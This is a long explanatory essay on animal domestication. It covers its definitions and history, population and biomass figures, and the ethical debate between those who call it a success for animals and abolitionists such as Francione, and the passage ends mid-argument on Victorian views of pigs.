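# Domestication: Survival in Large Numbers at the Cost of Autonomy

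## What domestication is, and two ways of judging it

Domestication is a relation, lasting many generations, in which one species controls the living conditions and breeding of another, which changes genetically as a result. Humans have domesticated dogs, sheep, goats, cattle, pigs, horses, chickens and several dozen other animals. These animals have become very numerous. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) puts humans, livestock and pets together at 94% of the total mass of mammals on Earth. People also took control of where most of these animals live, which of them breed and what shape their bodies take. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether this has been good for the animals. Some writers on artificial intelligence are interested in the question because humans may one day live under something more powerful than themselves.

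### Taming, captivity and commensal life

Taming means getting an individual animal used to people, with no inherited change. Myanmar's working elephants, about 5,000 animals used mostly in logging, are an example. Somenzi, Arantes and colleagues (2026), in *Population genomic assessment of semi-captive Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) from Myanmar*, describe elephants that haul and stack logs for around eight hours a day between the ages of 18 and 55. After work they roam the forest around the camp, feed themselves and mate unsupervised, frequently with wild bulls. The working population is therefore not genetically isolated from the wild one, and nobody controls its breeding. People have captured wild elephants to restock their herds for more than 3,000 years, according to *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants*, but have not produced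 a domestic elephant. The distinction between tame and domestic elephants may become less clear in future, because Myanmar outlawed wild capture in 1995 and the state timber company now relies mostly on calves born to its own females.

Captivity means confinement. A tiger born in a zoo lives behind a fence, and its keepers may choose its mate, but usually to preserve genetic diversity and limit selection, which is nearly the opposite of a cattle breeder's aim. Captivity can also fail before breeding starts. Lord and colleagues point out that in the largest attempt to domesticate zebras, the great majority of the animals died within a year without breeding. The attempt showed that zebras cope badly with confinement, but it did not test whether they could be domesticated.

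A commensal animal lives off another species' food or shelter without harming or helping it much. The house mouse is the usual example. When people in the Levant first settled, roughly 15,000 years ago, house mice displaced a wild relative around the settlements, and when people became more mobile again, the wild mouse came back. The house mice had adapted to human houses, though no one kept them or chose which ones bred.

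Specialists disagree about what counts as domestication. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) collects some fifty published definitions, going back to 1865, and sorts them by nine points on which they differ. These include whether the change must be heritable, whether it must benefit humans, whether it must benefit the other organism, and whether one party has to control the other. *What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) defines domestication as one species controlling the fitness of another to get resources or services from it. Lord and colleagues leave out control and define domestication as evolution in response to an environment that humans have made. They count a population as domestic if it cannot sustain itself anywhere else.

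That proposal has odd results. Bed bugs and house sparrows count as domestic, but horses do not, because they can maintain herds in the wild. Broiler chickens (the fast-growing birds that farmers raise for meat) fall outside the scale because they no longer sustain themselves at all. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects to the proposal and defends a definition closer to the traditional one: heritable change that makes a population more useful to people. Critics of defining domestication by control have a point about dogs. Between 76% and 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, and a village dog that scavenges and mates as it likes fits the definition at the head of this section poorly. Still, anyone asking how animals have fared under human power needs a definition that includes that power, which would exclude bed bugs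 because no one keeps them.

### Selection with and without a plan

Selective breeding means choosing which animals reproduce in order to change the traits of later generations. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin used the term "methodical selection" for deliberate breeding towards a particular result. The pigeon breeder Sir John Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for head and beak. Sheep breeders in Saxony put each merino on a table, studied it closely, and marked and graded it. They did this three times, months apart, before deciding which sheep should breed.

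Darwin thought another process, which he called unconscious selection, was more important for his argument. In his example, a man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those. He does not intend to change the breed, but over centuries it changes. Darwin took another example from the livestock writer William Youatt. Two farmers, Buckley and Burgess, each kept a flock of Leicester sheep from the same original stock and bred it pure for more than fifty years. Neither meant to change his sheep, but by the end the two flocks looked like different varieties. People who do not think about heredity can also change a breed by saving their most useful animals in a famine and letting the others die.

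Natural selection also acts on farm animals, since those that cope with confinement and human company leave more young than those that panic. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, read Darwin as placing selection on one continuum, from planned breeding to selection without human involvement.

Much of what happened to domesticated animals was unplanned. This makes it awkward to call the early stages of domestication a bargain or a crime, since both require someone who knew roughly what they were doing. Modern breeding companies, by contrast, choose which traits to breed for, measure the results and can stop.

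### When it happened

Dogs were the first domestic animal and the only one older than farming. Until recently, the earliest dog that geneticists could identify with certainty was about 10,900 years old. In *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic*, Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used DNA to identify a dog that died at Pınarbaşı, in Türkiye, about 15,800 years ago. Another dog, from Gough's Cave in England, is about 14,300 years old and closely related to it. A companion study, *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, found that a dog that lived in Switzerland about 14,200 years ago was already genetically closer to later European dogs than to Asian ones, so dogs must have begun to diverge well before then. Nobody yet knows where or when the first wolves became dogs, and published estimates of the date range from 135,000 to 15,000 years ago. Some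 much older bones that archaeologists had thought were from dogs, including a find about 34,000 years old from Goyet in Belgium, turned out to belong to extinct wolves.

| Animal | Where | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Eurasia, exact place unknown | at least 15,800 years ago |
| Goat, sheep, pig, cattle | Fertile Crescent, southwest Asia | 11,000–10,000 years ago |
| Pig (a separate origin) | China | 8,000 years ago |
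| Llama, alpaca | Peruvian Andes | 7,000–6,000 years ago |
| Horse | Central Asian steppe | 5,500 years ago, perhaps later |
| Chicken | Southeast Asia | 3,700–3,300 years ago |

The estimated date for the domestication of the chicken, now the world's most numerous bird, has by contrast moved later. Archaeologists used to place the first chickens in northern China as much as 8,000 years ago, although the wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, is a tropical bird that does not live there. *The earliest farmers of northwest China exploited grain-fed pheasants not chickens* (Barton, Bingham and colleagues, 2020) identified the birds kept by early farmers there as pheasants. Another early claim relied on bones from around 2000 BCE found at Mohenjo-Daro, a city in the Indus Valley. Specialists now doubt that those bones came from chickens, and they may also have slipped down from later layers. According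 to *Ancient DNA unravels the history of chickens in the Baltic Sea region*, the earliest unambiguous chickens come from Ban Non Wat in central Thailand, between 1650 and 1250 BCE, centuries after the Great Pyramid was built.

How each of these animals came to live with people, by drifting towards settlements or by capture, is a dispute of its own.

### Fitness and welfare

In biology, fitness is success in leaving descendants. Welfare is how well life goes for the individual animal. A growing population is evidence of fitness, but not direct evidence of how life feels to its members.

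A puppy with a misshapen skeleton would probably die young in a wild pack and leave no offspring. But if a breeder likes the look of it, finds it a mate and pays a vet to deliver the litters, it may have thousands of descendants within a few decades, many with the same bad joints. Its fitness would then be very high, even though its welfare was poor. By contrast, a healthy mongrel that is neutered at six months and dies at fourteen after a comfortable life has a fitness of zero. The first example is close to fact. Lord and colleagues write that dog breeders, by favouring deformed skeletons, have created populations that rarely produce healthy pups without a vet's help.

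Fitness and welfare usually go together in the wild, though not always, and keepers weaken that link. A wild animal in constant pain tends to feed, escape and breed badly, so traits that cause such pain tend to disappear. Once humans decide which animals breed, a painful trait can spread because they want it or want something else that comes with it. Darwin observed that domestic breeds have adapted to human use or fancy and "not indeed to the animal's or plant's own good". Keepers have reason to avoid some kinds of suffering, since a starving cow gives little milk, but they have much less reason to avoid suffering that doesn't make the animal less useful to them.

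An individual animal's fitness can also differ from that of its line. A broiler chicken goes to slaughter at around six weeks, long before it could breed, so its own fitness is zero. The line succeeds through separate parent flocks, and even those birds reproduce poorly unless farmers manage their feed closely.

Some definitions describe domestication as a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species by raising their fitness. "Benefit" here means leaving more descendants, and readers who take the word in its everyday sense will infer a claim about welfare that nobody has supported. The claim about descendants is also hard to prove, even for humans. Farming brought more food, but also worse teeth and vitamin deficiencies, and the measles virus most likely came from a cattle virus.

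### Three senses of autonomy

An animal could do well by both measures and still lack autonomy. Autonomy covers three separate things: being able to live without a keeper; controlling one's own movements, mating and young; and not being subject to another's unchecked power.

A feral pig, which descends from farm stock but lives without human care, has a great deal of autonomy. It finds its own food, goes where it likes, mates as it can and raises its own piglets. Feral pigs do an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States, and they thrive despite determined culling. People still have power over them, since they may shoot them more or less at will, but that power is difficult to use because the pigs are hard to find.

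An animal can be capable of living without people and still have little control over its own life. A dairy cow has almost none. The farmer decides where she is kept, usually has her artificially inseminated, and on most farms takes her calf away within days of birth. Yet some cows could probably survive without a keeper, since cattle have gone feral in several parts of the world, though a high-yielding cow would struggle.

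The loss of autonomy is harder to see in a well-loved dog. It may sleep on the bed and choose the route of its walk, and its owner may never mistreat it. But the owner can still sell it, neuter it or have it put down, and the dog has nobody to appeal to. Laws against cruelty limit what the owner may do, but other humans write those laws and decide whether to enforce them. Political philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will and that one cannot check, even if it never interferes. A kinder owner therefore gives the dog a better life without reducing the domination.

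### Butler's letter of 1863

The comparison between domesticated animals and humans living with machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman running a sheep station in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He applied Darwin's ideas to machines. He argued that machines descend from earlier machines, as the watch descends from the clocks of the thirteenth century, and that usefulness to humans does for them what natural selection does for animals. He wrote that people keep giving machines more power and more capacity to regulate themselves, and he predicted that machines would eventually become the superior race and humans would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man".

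Butler expected humans to be "probably better off" domesticated by machines than in their present wild condition. He argued that people generally treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness, and that even meat-eating had added far more to animals' happiness than it had taken away. Machines could not eat humans as humans eat sheep, he thought, and they would also be kind out of self-interest, because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them.

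The argument from need is weaker than it looks. A keeper who depends on animals has good reason to keep them alive, numerous, and healthy enough to be useful, but these are mostly matters of fitness. The keeper's reason also lasts only as long as the need does. Butler recognized this when he allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own and noted that machinery was already helping to make machinery.

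In the last lines, however, he called for war to the death against every machine. He added that if people found they could no longer do without machines, this would only prove that their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant either half of the letter, but he judged the same future by two standards, as a comfortable life and as bondage, and did not try to reconcile them. People have used the comparison ever since, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in his remark about machines keeping people as pets.

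Those who write about the animals themselves have mostly taken one of three positions. Some hold that domestication has been a success for the animals, which have multiplied under human protection while their wild relatives have dwindled. Abolitionists hold that it is unjust however kindly people do it, because it creates dependent beings wholly in the power of others, and that humans should stop breeding domesticated animals. Others hold that the relationship can be just if humans accept the animals as members of a shared society and give them the rights of membership.

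## The view that domestication has been a success for the animals

In *The Covenant of the Wild: Why Animals Chose Domestication* (1992), Stephen Budiansky, an American journalist who had taken up farming, makes the best-known case that domestication has been good for the animals. He argues that, from the end of the last ice age onwards, some species did better by joining humans than they would have by staying wild. His main evidence is how many of their descendants are now alive.

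### Budiansky's bargain

Budiansky began with the animals that ended up on farms. Most were opportunists that could live at forest edges, on land the glaciers had just left, or on ground people had disturbed. In a review of *The Covenant of the Wild*, Dickison calls them "animal weeds". Most also lived in groups with a dominance order that a human could join. Budiansky thought that life near people favoured neoteny, in which animals keep juvenile traits into adulthood. Young animals are curious, beg for food and are less particular than adults about which species they treat as their own.

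"Chose" is shorthand for this process, since the animals did not compare the two ways of life. Archaeologists still disagree about how far animals approached people and how far people captured them. Budiansky argued that the change took more than a thousand years in most species. He thought this was too slow for a human plan and concluded that natural selection must have caused most of the change.

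*Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, a review of Budiansky's book in First Things, describes domestication as an exchange in which the animals gave up their independence and became permanent juveniles in need of human care. In return they gained protection, and their numbers grew while wild species struggled. Budiansky included cattle raised for slaughter, whose kind survives in exchange for their meat. He believed that horses would have died out without domestication. He also quoted the dog biologist Raymond Coppinger, who said that the lion had lost out to "the cooperative strategy of the house cat".

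Penn Museum's *Wild Animals Ain't So Wild, Domesticating Them Not So Difficult* calls domestication a cooperative process between two species and adds that humans became domesticated too. The Land's *Where The Wild Things Went* lists three routes into domestication and finds an advantage for the animals in each. Dogs, cats, pigs and poultry shared human food, grazing animals ate what was left of the crops, and horses and donkeys got a richer diet of grain in return for their muscle power.

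Budiansky also attacked the romantic picture of the wild, in which animals are free and well fed. He observed that a mouse caught in a humane trap and released in the woods either comes back to the house or freezes, starves or gets eaten. The fair comparison for a farm animal is therefore with a real wild animal, which has parasites, goes hungry and usually dies young.

Budiansky argued that humans, as the dominant partner in the bargain, are responsible for the animals whether or not they want that responsibility, and he did not conclude that people may treat animals as they like. The reviewer in First Things found little content in this responsibility beyond accepting that evolution takes its course. The complaint has some force. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Covenant of the Wild*, Budiansky thought that people who stop a farmer docking a lamb's tail are arrogantly interfering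 in an evolutionary process. If so, it is hard to see what the responsibility would forbid.

A bigger difficulty is that the animals that are harmed are not the ones that benefit. A bullock is killed, and the benefit goes to cattle as a kind, which in practice means cattle that have not yet been born. A species has no feelings, so it cannot enjoy its own survival. Budiansky's bargain is a reasonable explanation of why domesticated animals spread, but whether it has been good for bullocks depends on what their lives are like.

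### The counts

Domesticated animals are certainly numerous. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which collects livestock figures from governments, counted about 1.55 billion cattle in 2022, according to *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis of four geographically distinct Holstein cattle*. The Indian education company StudyIQ puts the 2025 populations at 25 to 26 billion chickens, about 1 billion pigs and about 2 billion sheep and goats, though the figure for sheep and goats is probably low.

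Dogs are harder to count because most have no owner to report them. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives a range of 700 million to 1 billion. Grey wolves, their closest wild relatives, number in the low hundreds of thousands, so there are thousands of dogs for every wolf.

Biologists often prefer to compare biomass, the total weight of a group's living members, because a mouse and an elephant are equal in a count. In October 2025, Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues published the first estimate of the biomass of all mammals for every period since 1850. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), the biomass of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while that of humans and domesticated mammals together rose to about 1,100 million.

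| Group | 1850 (million tonnes) | Today (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 420 |
| Domesticated mammals | about 140 | about 680 |
| Wild land mammals | 50 | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 130 | 40 |

The team used different evidence for each row. For humans and livestock, they multiplied good population records by average body weights. People have become far more numerous since 1850, and about 30% heavier. For whales and seals, the team used models that combine population estimates with whaling records. If researchers know roughly how many whales are alive now, how many whalers killed and how fast whales breed, they can work out how many there must have been before.

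The figures for wild land mammals are the weakest. *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals* (Pinnock, 2025) reports that the team had historical estimates for only 37 large species, out of about 6,400 mammal species known today. They assumed that the biomass of the smaller animals had not changed since 1850. Many of those have probably declined too, so the true fall may be larger.

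Even the present number of wild land mammals is in dispute. For a 2023 paper, the same group found population reports for about 6% of land mammal species and used a statistical model to estimate the rest from traits such as body size and range. Critics led by Luca Santini used local population densities instead and got a total of 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that about 85% of that weight came from ten species, and that the method gives population sizes far above what specialists accept. By either estimate, wild land mammals together weigh less than a tenth as much as domesticated ones.

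The rise in livestock and the fall in wild mammals are only partly connected. About three-quarters of the fall in wild mammal biomass happened at sea, where the cause was industrial whaling rather than livestock. On land the connection is closer, because farmers cleared habitat for pasture and feed crops. But fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and better crops also allowed people to feed far more animals than the land had supported before, so livestock did not simply replace wild animals tonne for tonne.

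### How many wild herbivores there used to be

Estimates of the total weight of large animals on land before farming differ by a factor of four, so it is unclear how much more the land supports now. Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* that the usual figure is much too low. They trace it to a 2008 paper by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky, which they read as putting the total near the end of the ice age at about 200 million tonnes. Barnosky described his inputs only as the most reasonable ones he could find. In 2016 another group estimated the number of large herbivores from methane trapped in ice cores, since many plant-eaters belch methane, and their data add up to about 800 million tonnes.

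Manzano and colleagues then made their own estimate from the area of land and the density of animals on it. They assumed 10 tonnes of herbivores per square kilometre on about 62 million square kilometres of grassland and open woodland, which gives 620 million tonnes. They assumed 1 tonne per square kilometre on another 71 million square kilometres of desert, rainforest and other poor grazing. The total is roughly 700 million tonnes, about what all domesticated mammals weigh today.

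Several independent cases support a density of around 10 tonnes. The ice-age Siberian steppe had about that much, as did the North American prairie when bison grazed it. Spain had 10.7 tonnes of livestock per square kilometre in 1750, according to a royal survey. The weak step is applying the same figure to all open land. Average densities in Africa's more productive protected areas are closer to 7 tonnes, which would reduce the total to about 500 million. Manzano and colleagues reply that fences, farms and blocked migration routes keep those parks below their natural level.

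Livestock are a Darwinian success on either estimate, since they eat what wild herbivores used to eat. The dispute matters more to anyone who thinks domestication was good because it increased the amount of animal life. There is now several times as much large-animal life on land as before farming if Barnosky was right, whereas on Manzano and colleagues' estimate, domesticated mammals have done little more than replace wild ones.

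### Weight, births and length of life

Whether cattle or chickens appear more successful depends on the measure. Chickens outnumber cattle by about 17 to 1, but cattle weigh around 420 million tonnes in total, about 14 times as much as all the world's poultry. Biomass is a fair guide to how much food and land a kind of animal uses, but it poorly reflects how many individuals there are whose lives can go well or badly.

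A headcount also misses most of the chickens. FAO's figure for a country's livestock is the number present when officials count them, usually near the start of the year. Suppose a farmer's shed holds 20,000 broilers. The birds go to slaughter at six weeks, the farmer spends two weeks cleaning the shed, and then 20,000 new chicks arrive. At six and a half cycles a year, about 130,000 birds pass through the shed, but an inspector would never find more than 20,000 there. If the birds took twelve weeks to grow, the inspector would count the same number, but only about 74,000 would pass through in a year. Breeders who speed up growth therefore increase the number of lives, and shorten them, without changing the headcount.

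Worldwide, people killed 2,400 chickens a second for meat in 2022, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*. That is about 76 billion in a year, roughly three times the number alive at any moment. If all of them were broilers killed at six weeks old, only about 9 billion would be alive at once. Laying hens, breeding birds and slower-growing chickens make up the rest of the living population.

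In a steady population, the number alive equals the number born each year multiplied by the average lifespan. Dividing the number alive by the number killed each year therefore gives a rough average age at death. The sheep and goat figure below uses the daily totals in Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day*.

| Animal | Alive at one time | Killed for meat in a year | Rough average lifespan |
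|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 26 billion | 76 billion | 4 months |
| Pigs | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 8 months |
| Sheep and goats | 2 billion | 1.1 billion | nearly 2 years |
| Cattle | 1.55 billion | 0.3 billion | 5 years |

These lifespans are overestimates because they exclude animals that die on the farm. For chickens, they also exclude the male chicks that hatcheries kill because they will never lay eggs. Thornton (2019) notes that the usual slaughter figures omit these chicks.

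Most wild birds die before they are a year old, so a defender of domestication can fairly say that a junglefowl chick eaten by a snake in its second week has done no better than a broiler. But some junglefowl grow up, breed and live for years, which almost no broilers do.

The number of land animals slaughtered each year is still rising. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) puts it at 87.9 billion in 2024, up by 1.85% while the human population grew by 0.87%. If success means births, domesticated birds are more successful every year. But births would also increase if the industry killed each bird a week earlier and replaced it at once.

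### Holstein cattle and genetic diversity

A population can also be huge but have very little genetic variety. The standard example is the Holstein, the black and white dairy cow. FAO's *Roles, Uses and Values of Animal Genetic Resources* counts more than 52 million of them in 81 countries. They make up about 3.3% of the world's cattle and produce at least 17% of the world's cow's milk.

Geneticists measure genetic diversity with a quantity called effective population size. This is the size of an ideal population that would lose diversity at the same rate as the real one. In the ideal population, animals mate at random and each has the same chance of leaving young. If the effective size is *N*, inbreeding rises by about 1/(2*N*) each generation, or about 1% when *N* is 50.

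The effective size of a dairy breed is so small mainly because a few bulls father most of the calves. When the numbers of breeding males and females differ, the effective size is four times the number of males multiplied by the number of females, divided by their sum. Ten bulls and 10,000 cows therefore have an effective size of about 40. Adding another 10,000 cows would hardly change it, because half of every calf's genes would still come from the same ten bulls.

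Artificial insemination allows one Holstein bull with highly productive daughters to father many thousands of calves in several countries. Estimates of the breed's effective population size range from 49 to 127 in six countries, including Australia, Denmark and the United States. *Effect of recent and ancient inbreeding on production and fertility traits* cites a later estimate of only 43 to 66 for North America. According to *Genetic Diversity in the Italian Holstein Dairy Cattle*, most cattle populations had an effective size in the tens of thousands before breeders set up herdbooks, the registers that closed breeds to outside animals.

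Effective size describes how fast a population is losing genetic variety, not how close it is to dying out, and breeders can slow the loss. Canadian Holstein breeders slowed it for a while after 2000, when they began to take account of how closely animals were related. But from 2010 to 2018 inbreeding in Canada rose by 0.23% a year, almost three times as fast as in the decade before. Inbred animals are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents, which tends to reduce their fertility and milk production. A breed with little variety is also harder to adapt if a new disease appears or farmers need a different kind of cow.

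Holsteins also make it less clear whose success the numbers measure. Most Holstein bull calves never breed, and the 52 million cows are mainly evidence of the extraordinary reproductive success of a few dozen sires.

### Harari's objection and the reply to it

The historian Yuval Noah Harari accepts that farm animals are numerous but rejects the conclusion that domestication has been a success for them. If numbers measure success, he writes, then chickens, cows and pigs are the most successful animals that have ever lived, but their success came with suffering on a scale that no animals had known before. In his explanation, wild cattle evolved a strong need to stay with their mothers, to play and to live in a herd, because calves without those needs tended to die. A calf on a farm still feels these needs, but it can survive and grow without its mother or a herd because people feed and protect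 it, so a farmer loses little by ignoring them.

Fitness and welfare should diverge when keepers can supply by other means what an animal's own behaviour used to secure. Chickens are a good example. For most of their history with people, hens had to go outdoors, because birds kept inside without sunlight developed weak bones and birds crowded together died of disease. Then farmers learned to add vitamin D to the feed, and vaccines and antibiotics made crowding survivable. The hens still wanted to scratch and forage, but their owners no longer needed to let them. Even if the hens of 1800 had a bargain with their keepers, hens had no say in this change to its terms.

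Defenders of domestication reply that unhappy animals are unhappy because they are badly kept. A cow that spends the summer on good pasture, with company, food and a vet, is just as domesticated as one that never leaves a shed. Slow Boring's *The domestication of people and animals* takes this position. It calls the lives of most farm animals horrifying, but says a future with contented cows and free-range chickens would be better than one with none, and notes that some countries have already banned the worst cages. This view depends on a claim that philosophers dispute, that bringing an animal into existence can benefit it if its life is good.

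The reply is right about domestication in general, since nothing in the definition requires a cage and many dogs live well. But for chickens, at least, the reply is hard to reconcile with the argument from numbers. According to the same article, farmers crowd chickens together because that is the cheapest way to support so many of them. There are 26 billion chickens because chicken is cheap, and it is cheap partly because the birds grow fast in very little space. If farmers gave every bird a good life, meat and eggs would cost more and people would probably keep far fewer chickens. Similarly, there are fewer working horses now than a century ago, though many of those that remain live better.

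Harari's objection rests mostly on industrial farming, which is about a century old, while domestication goes back more than ten thousand years. It applies much less to a goat in a village herd in 1500, which may well have eaten better and met fewer predators than a wild goat. Nobody measured the welfare of either animal, so both sides are guessing about the typical domesticated life over the whole period.

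### The first farmers

Human numbers also grew after people took up farming, from perhaps 2 million around 8000 BCE to 1.3 billion by 1870. Yet the economic historian Brad DeLong, quoted in Slow Boring, thinks ordinary people in 1870 lived little better than people had ten thousand years earlier. Skeletons suggest that many lived worse for a long time. In many regions, early farmers were shorter than the foragers before them and had more tooth decay and more signs of childhood illness and hunger.

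Disease takes time to mark bone, so someone who dies quickly of an infection leaves a healthier-looking skeleton than someone who survives it for years. Some of the damage in farmers' bones may therefore come from people who lived long enough for it to develop. The loss of height is harder to explain this way, though it varies by region.

Farming could spread without making people healthier because settled people had more children. A family on the move can carry only so many infants. When the Nunamiut, an Inuit group in Alaska, gave up their mobile life in the 1950s, their birth rate doubled. Farmers in prehistoric Europe also had growing families, and some left to find new land. Over the centuries they outnumbered and displaced the hunter-gatherers. This could happen whether or not people preferred farming, just as the number of caged hens could grow whether or not hens preferred cages.

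The parallel supports Harari because it is a second case of numbers rising while individuals did worse, this time in humans, whose health can be judged from their bones. It also supports Budiansky's admirers, because most people today do not regard farming as a disaster and are glad that there are billions of humans, many of whom live far better than any forager did.

Human living standards rose after 1870 because technology began to improve faster than the population grew, and because in many countries ordinary people gained enough political power to keep a share of the gains. Farm animals benefited from some of the technology, such as vaccines, but they could not demand a share of the other gains, so any improvement in their lives has depended on what their keepers were willing to pay for.

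## The view that domestication is unjust however kindly it is done

Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University who lives with rescued dogs, calls his position abolitionism. In *Pets* (The Abolitionist Approach, 2012), he says that if only two dogs remained in the universe, he would not let them breed, even if all their descendants would have homes as loving as his own. Harari's objection to farming weakens as farms improve, but Francione's would apply however good a dog's home is.

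### Francione's argument

Francione has developed the argument over about thirty years, in books including *Animals as Persons* (2008) and, with Anna Charlton, *Animal Rights: The Abolitionist Approach* (2015). It starts from sentience, or subjective awareness. Francione holds that any sentient being has an interest in continuing to live and a right not to be used purely as a resource. As openDemocracy's *Why we must respect rights of all sentient animals* explains, such a right holds even when violating it would benefit society. Most people already believe that humans, including those who cannot reason, have this right.

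He argues that an animal cannot have this right while it is property, because its owner decides what its interests are worth. His website essay *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?* compares a dog to a car. The law protects an owner's choice to change a car's oil every thousand miles or to treat a dog as family, but it also protects the choice to keep a dog outside as a guard, with minimal food and shelter and no affection. Calling the owner a "guardian" makes no difference if the guardian may still have a healthy dog killed. In Animal Freedom's interview *Francione on the State of the U.S. Animal Rights Movement*, he said he was less interested in whether a cow could sue a farmer than in "why we have the cow in the first place".

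Francione then supposes that the law has changed so that nobody owns dogs or cats and people must treat them much as they treat children. Nobody may keep a guard dog or a show cat, or have an animal killed except in the kind of case where some people accept assisted suicide for humans. Even then, he thinks it would be wrong to breed them. He argues that people have bred these animals to be compliant and dependent, and that the animals rely on humans to decide when they eat, sleep, exercise and relieve themselves. Most children grow out of such dependence, but dogs never do. Kindness may make a dog happy, but the dog still spends its life in what he calls a "netherworld of vulnerability", not fully part of either the human world or the animal one.

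Francione concludes that people should care for the domesticated animals now alive, whom he compares to refugees, but stop breeding more. He and Charlton argued this in an essay against pet keeping, published in Aeon magazine in September 2016. Harthorne (2016), in *It's Time to End Pet Ownership*, reports that they also wanted to end zoos, aquariums and the eating of animal products.

### Cruelty, and Regan's theory of rights

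For Francione, a cow kept as a resource is wronged even if she is kept well and dies painlessly. Most people who object to cruelty would see little wrong in her treatment, because they accept what he calls, in *The problems of animal welfare and the importance of vegan education*, the animal welfare approach. They think humans may use animals if they treat them humanely and cause no unnecessary suffering.

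The American philosopher Tom Regan also rejected the welfare approach. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) he argued that some animals have inherent value, which does not depend on their usefulness to anyone else, because each is the "subject of a life". Healey and Pepper (2025), in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, explain that such a creature not only feels pleasure and pain but also has preferences and can act to satisfy them. Francione requires only sentience, so his theory may protect some simpler animals that Regan's leaves out. Regan also thought that a normal human loses more by dying than a dog does, and that people in an overloaded lifeboat should put the dog overboard before a person. Francione rejects the idea that less rational beings have less moral value.

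Regan's theory rules out raising animals for meat, however gently, because doing so treats them as a means of feeding others. Holroyd (2024), in a thesis on animal ownership, lists Regan alongside Francione among those who think owning animals is necessarily unjust. But the wrong Regan describes is using animals as a means, and a couple who kept a dog entirely for the dog's sake would not obviously be doing that. To condemn the couple as well, Francione needs his further claim that it is wrong to create a dependent animal at all.

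### Owning, making dependent and controlling reproduction

Owning an animal, making it dependent, and controlling whether it reproduces may each be wrong. Suppose Juno, a healthy mongrel, lives with people who love her, have plenty of money and never lose their temper.

Parliament could abolish the ownership of animals, and Juno could still live with the same people. They would become something like foster parents, answerable to a court and unable to sell her or have her killed for convenience, but they would still decide where she slept and whom she met.

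Most of her dependence would remain, since a dog in a city flat cannot find its own food or let itself out. Some of it comes from breeding, and some from an upbringing in which people control the animal from infancy and keep it from learning to manage alone. Francione goes too far when he writes that domesticated animals "cannot survive independently in the wild", since feral pigs do.

Juno's people would also still control her reproduction. They could neuter her, choose her mate or keep her away from male dogs. If they let her mate as she liked, someone would soon have to decide what to do with the puppies, and later with any litters those puppies had. Healey and Pepper say that no way of living with companion animals avoids significant control of this kind.

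They therefore base their case for abolishing pet keeping on power rather than property. They argue that when one party has great power over another, only the weaker party's interests can justify that power. Parents may enjoy raising a child, but their enjoyment does not justify their authority. Likewise, Juno's people cannot justify their power over her by their wish for company or their hope that a pet will teach their children about love and death.

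Healey and Pepper argue that Juno's need for care does not justify domestication. They imagine a woman, Anna, who pushes a child into a pond because she enjoys giving orders and knows that only she can direct the rescue. The bystanders ought to obey her, since otherwise the child will drown, but her power over them is not legitimate, because she created the need for it. Likewise, owners must care for existing dogs but cannot cite those dogs' needs as a reason to breed more dogs that need care. No living owner began domestication, but Healey and Pepper argue that owners share responsibility for continuing it, just as men born in the early nineteenth century shared responsibility for maintaining institutions that gave them power over women, even though they had not invented them.

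They also argue that Juno has an interest in controlling her own body and surroundings. The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane denies that animals have an interest in control for its own sake, because they cannot reflect on their values or revise a plan of life. Healey and Pepper borrow an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Adults have a right to decide whether to eat a third chocolate bar, even though the decision isn't part of a life plan and they may well choose badly. If control matters even there, Healey and Pepper argue, it matters because the experience belongs to the person having it, and the same is true of a dog. The example helps their case but doesn't settle it, because the person with the chocolate bar can also make life plans. Cochrane could say that other people should leave that person's small choices alone because they cannot reliably tell small choices from large ones.

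Even in an ideal home, Juno is at risk because her people are her only source of food and medicine and could stop providing either. This is close to domination in the political sense. Some of this is also true of a small child. Healey (2025) replies in *Pets and Power* that parents may appeal to their interest in having children and to rights over their own bodies. Those justifications do not extend to breeding dogs. Healey adds that parents normally raise children to become independent.

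### Stephen's pig and Salt's reply

Defenders of domestication can answer that without people Juno would not exist. Victorian writers debated the same point about pigs. In August 1893 the English critic Leslie Stephen wrote in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* that the pig has "a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon", since if nobody ate pork there would be no pigs. The pig dies early, he wrote, but "makes a good bargain of it" because it gets a good sty, plenty to eat every day, and keepers with the strongest possible interest in its health.

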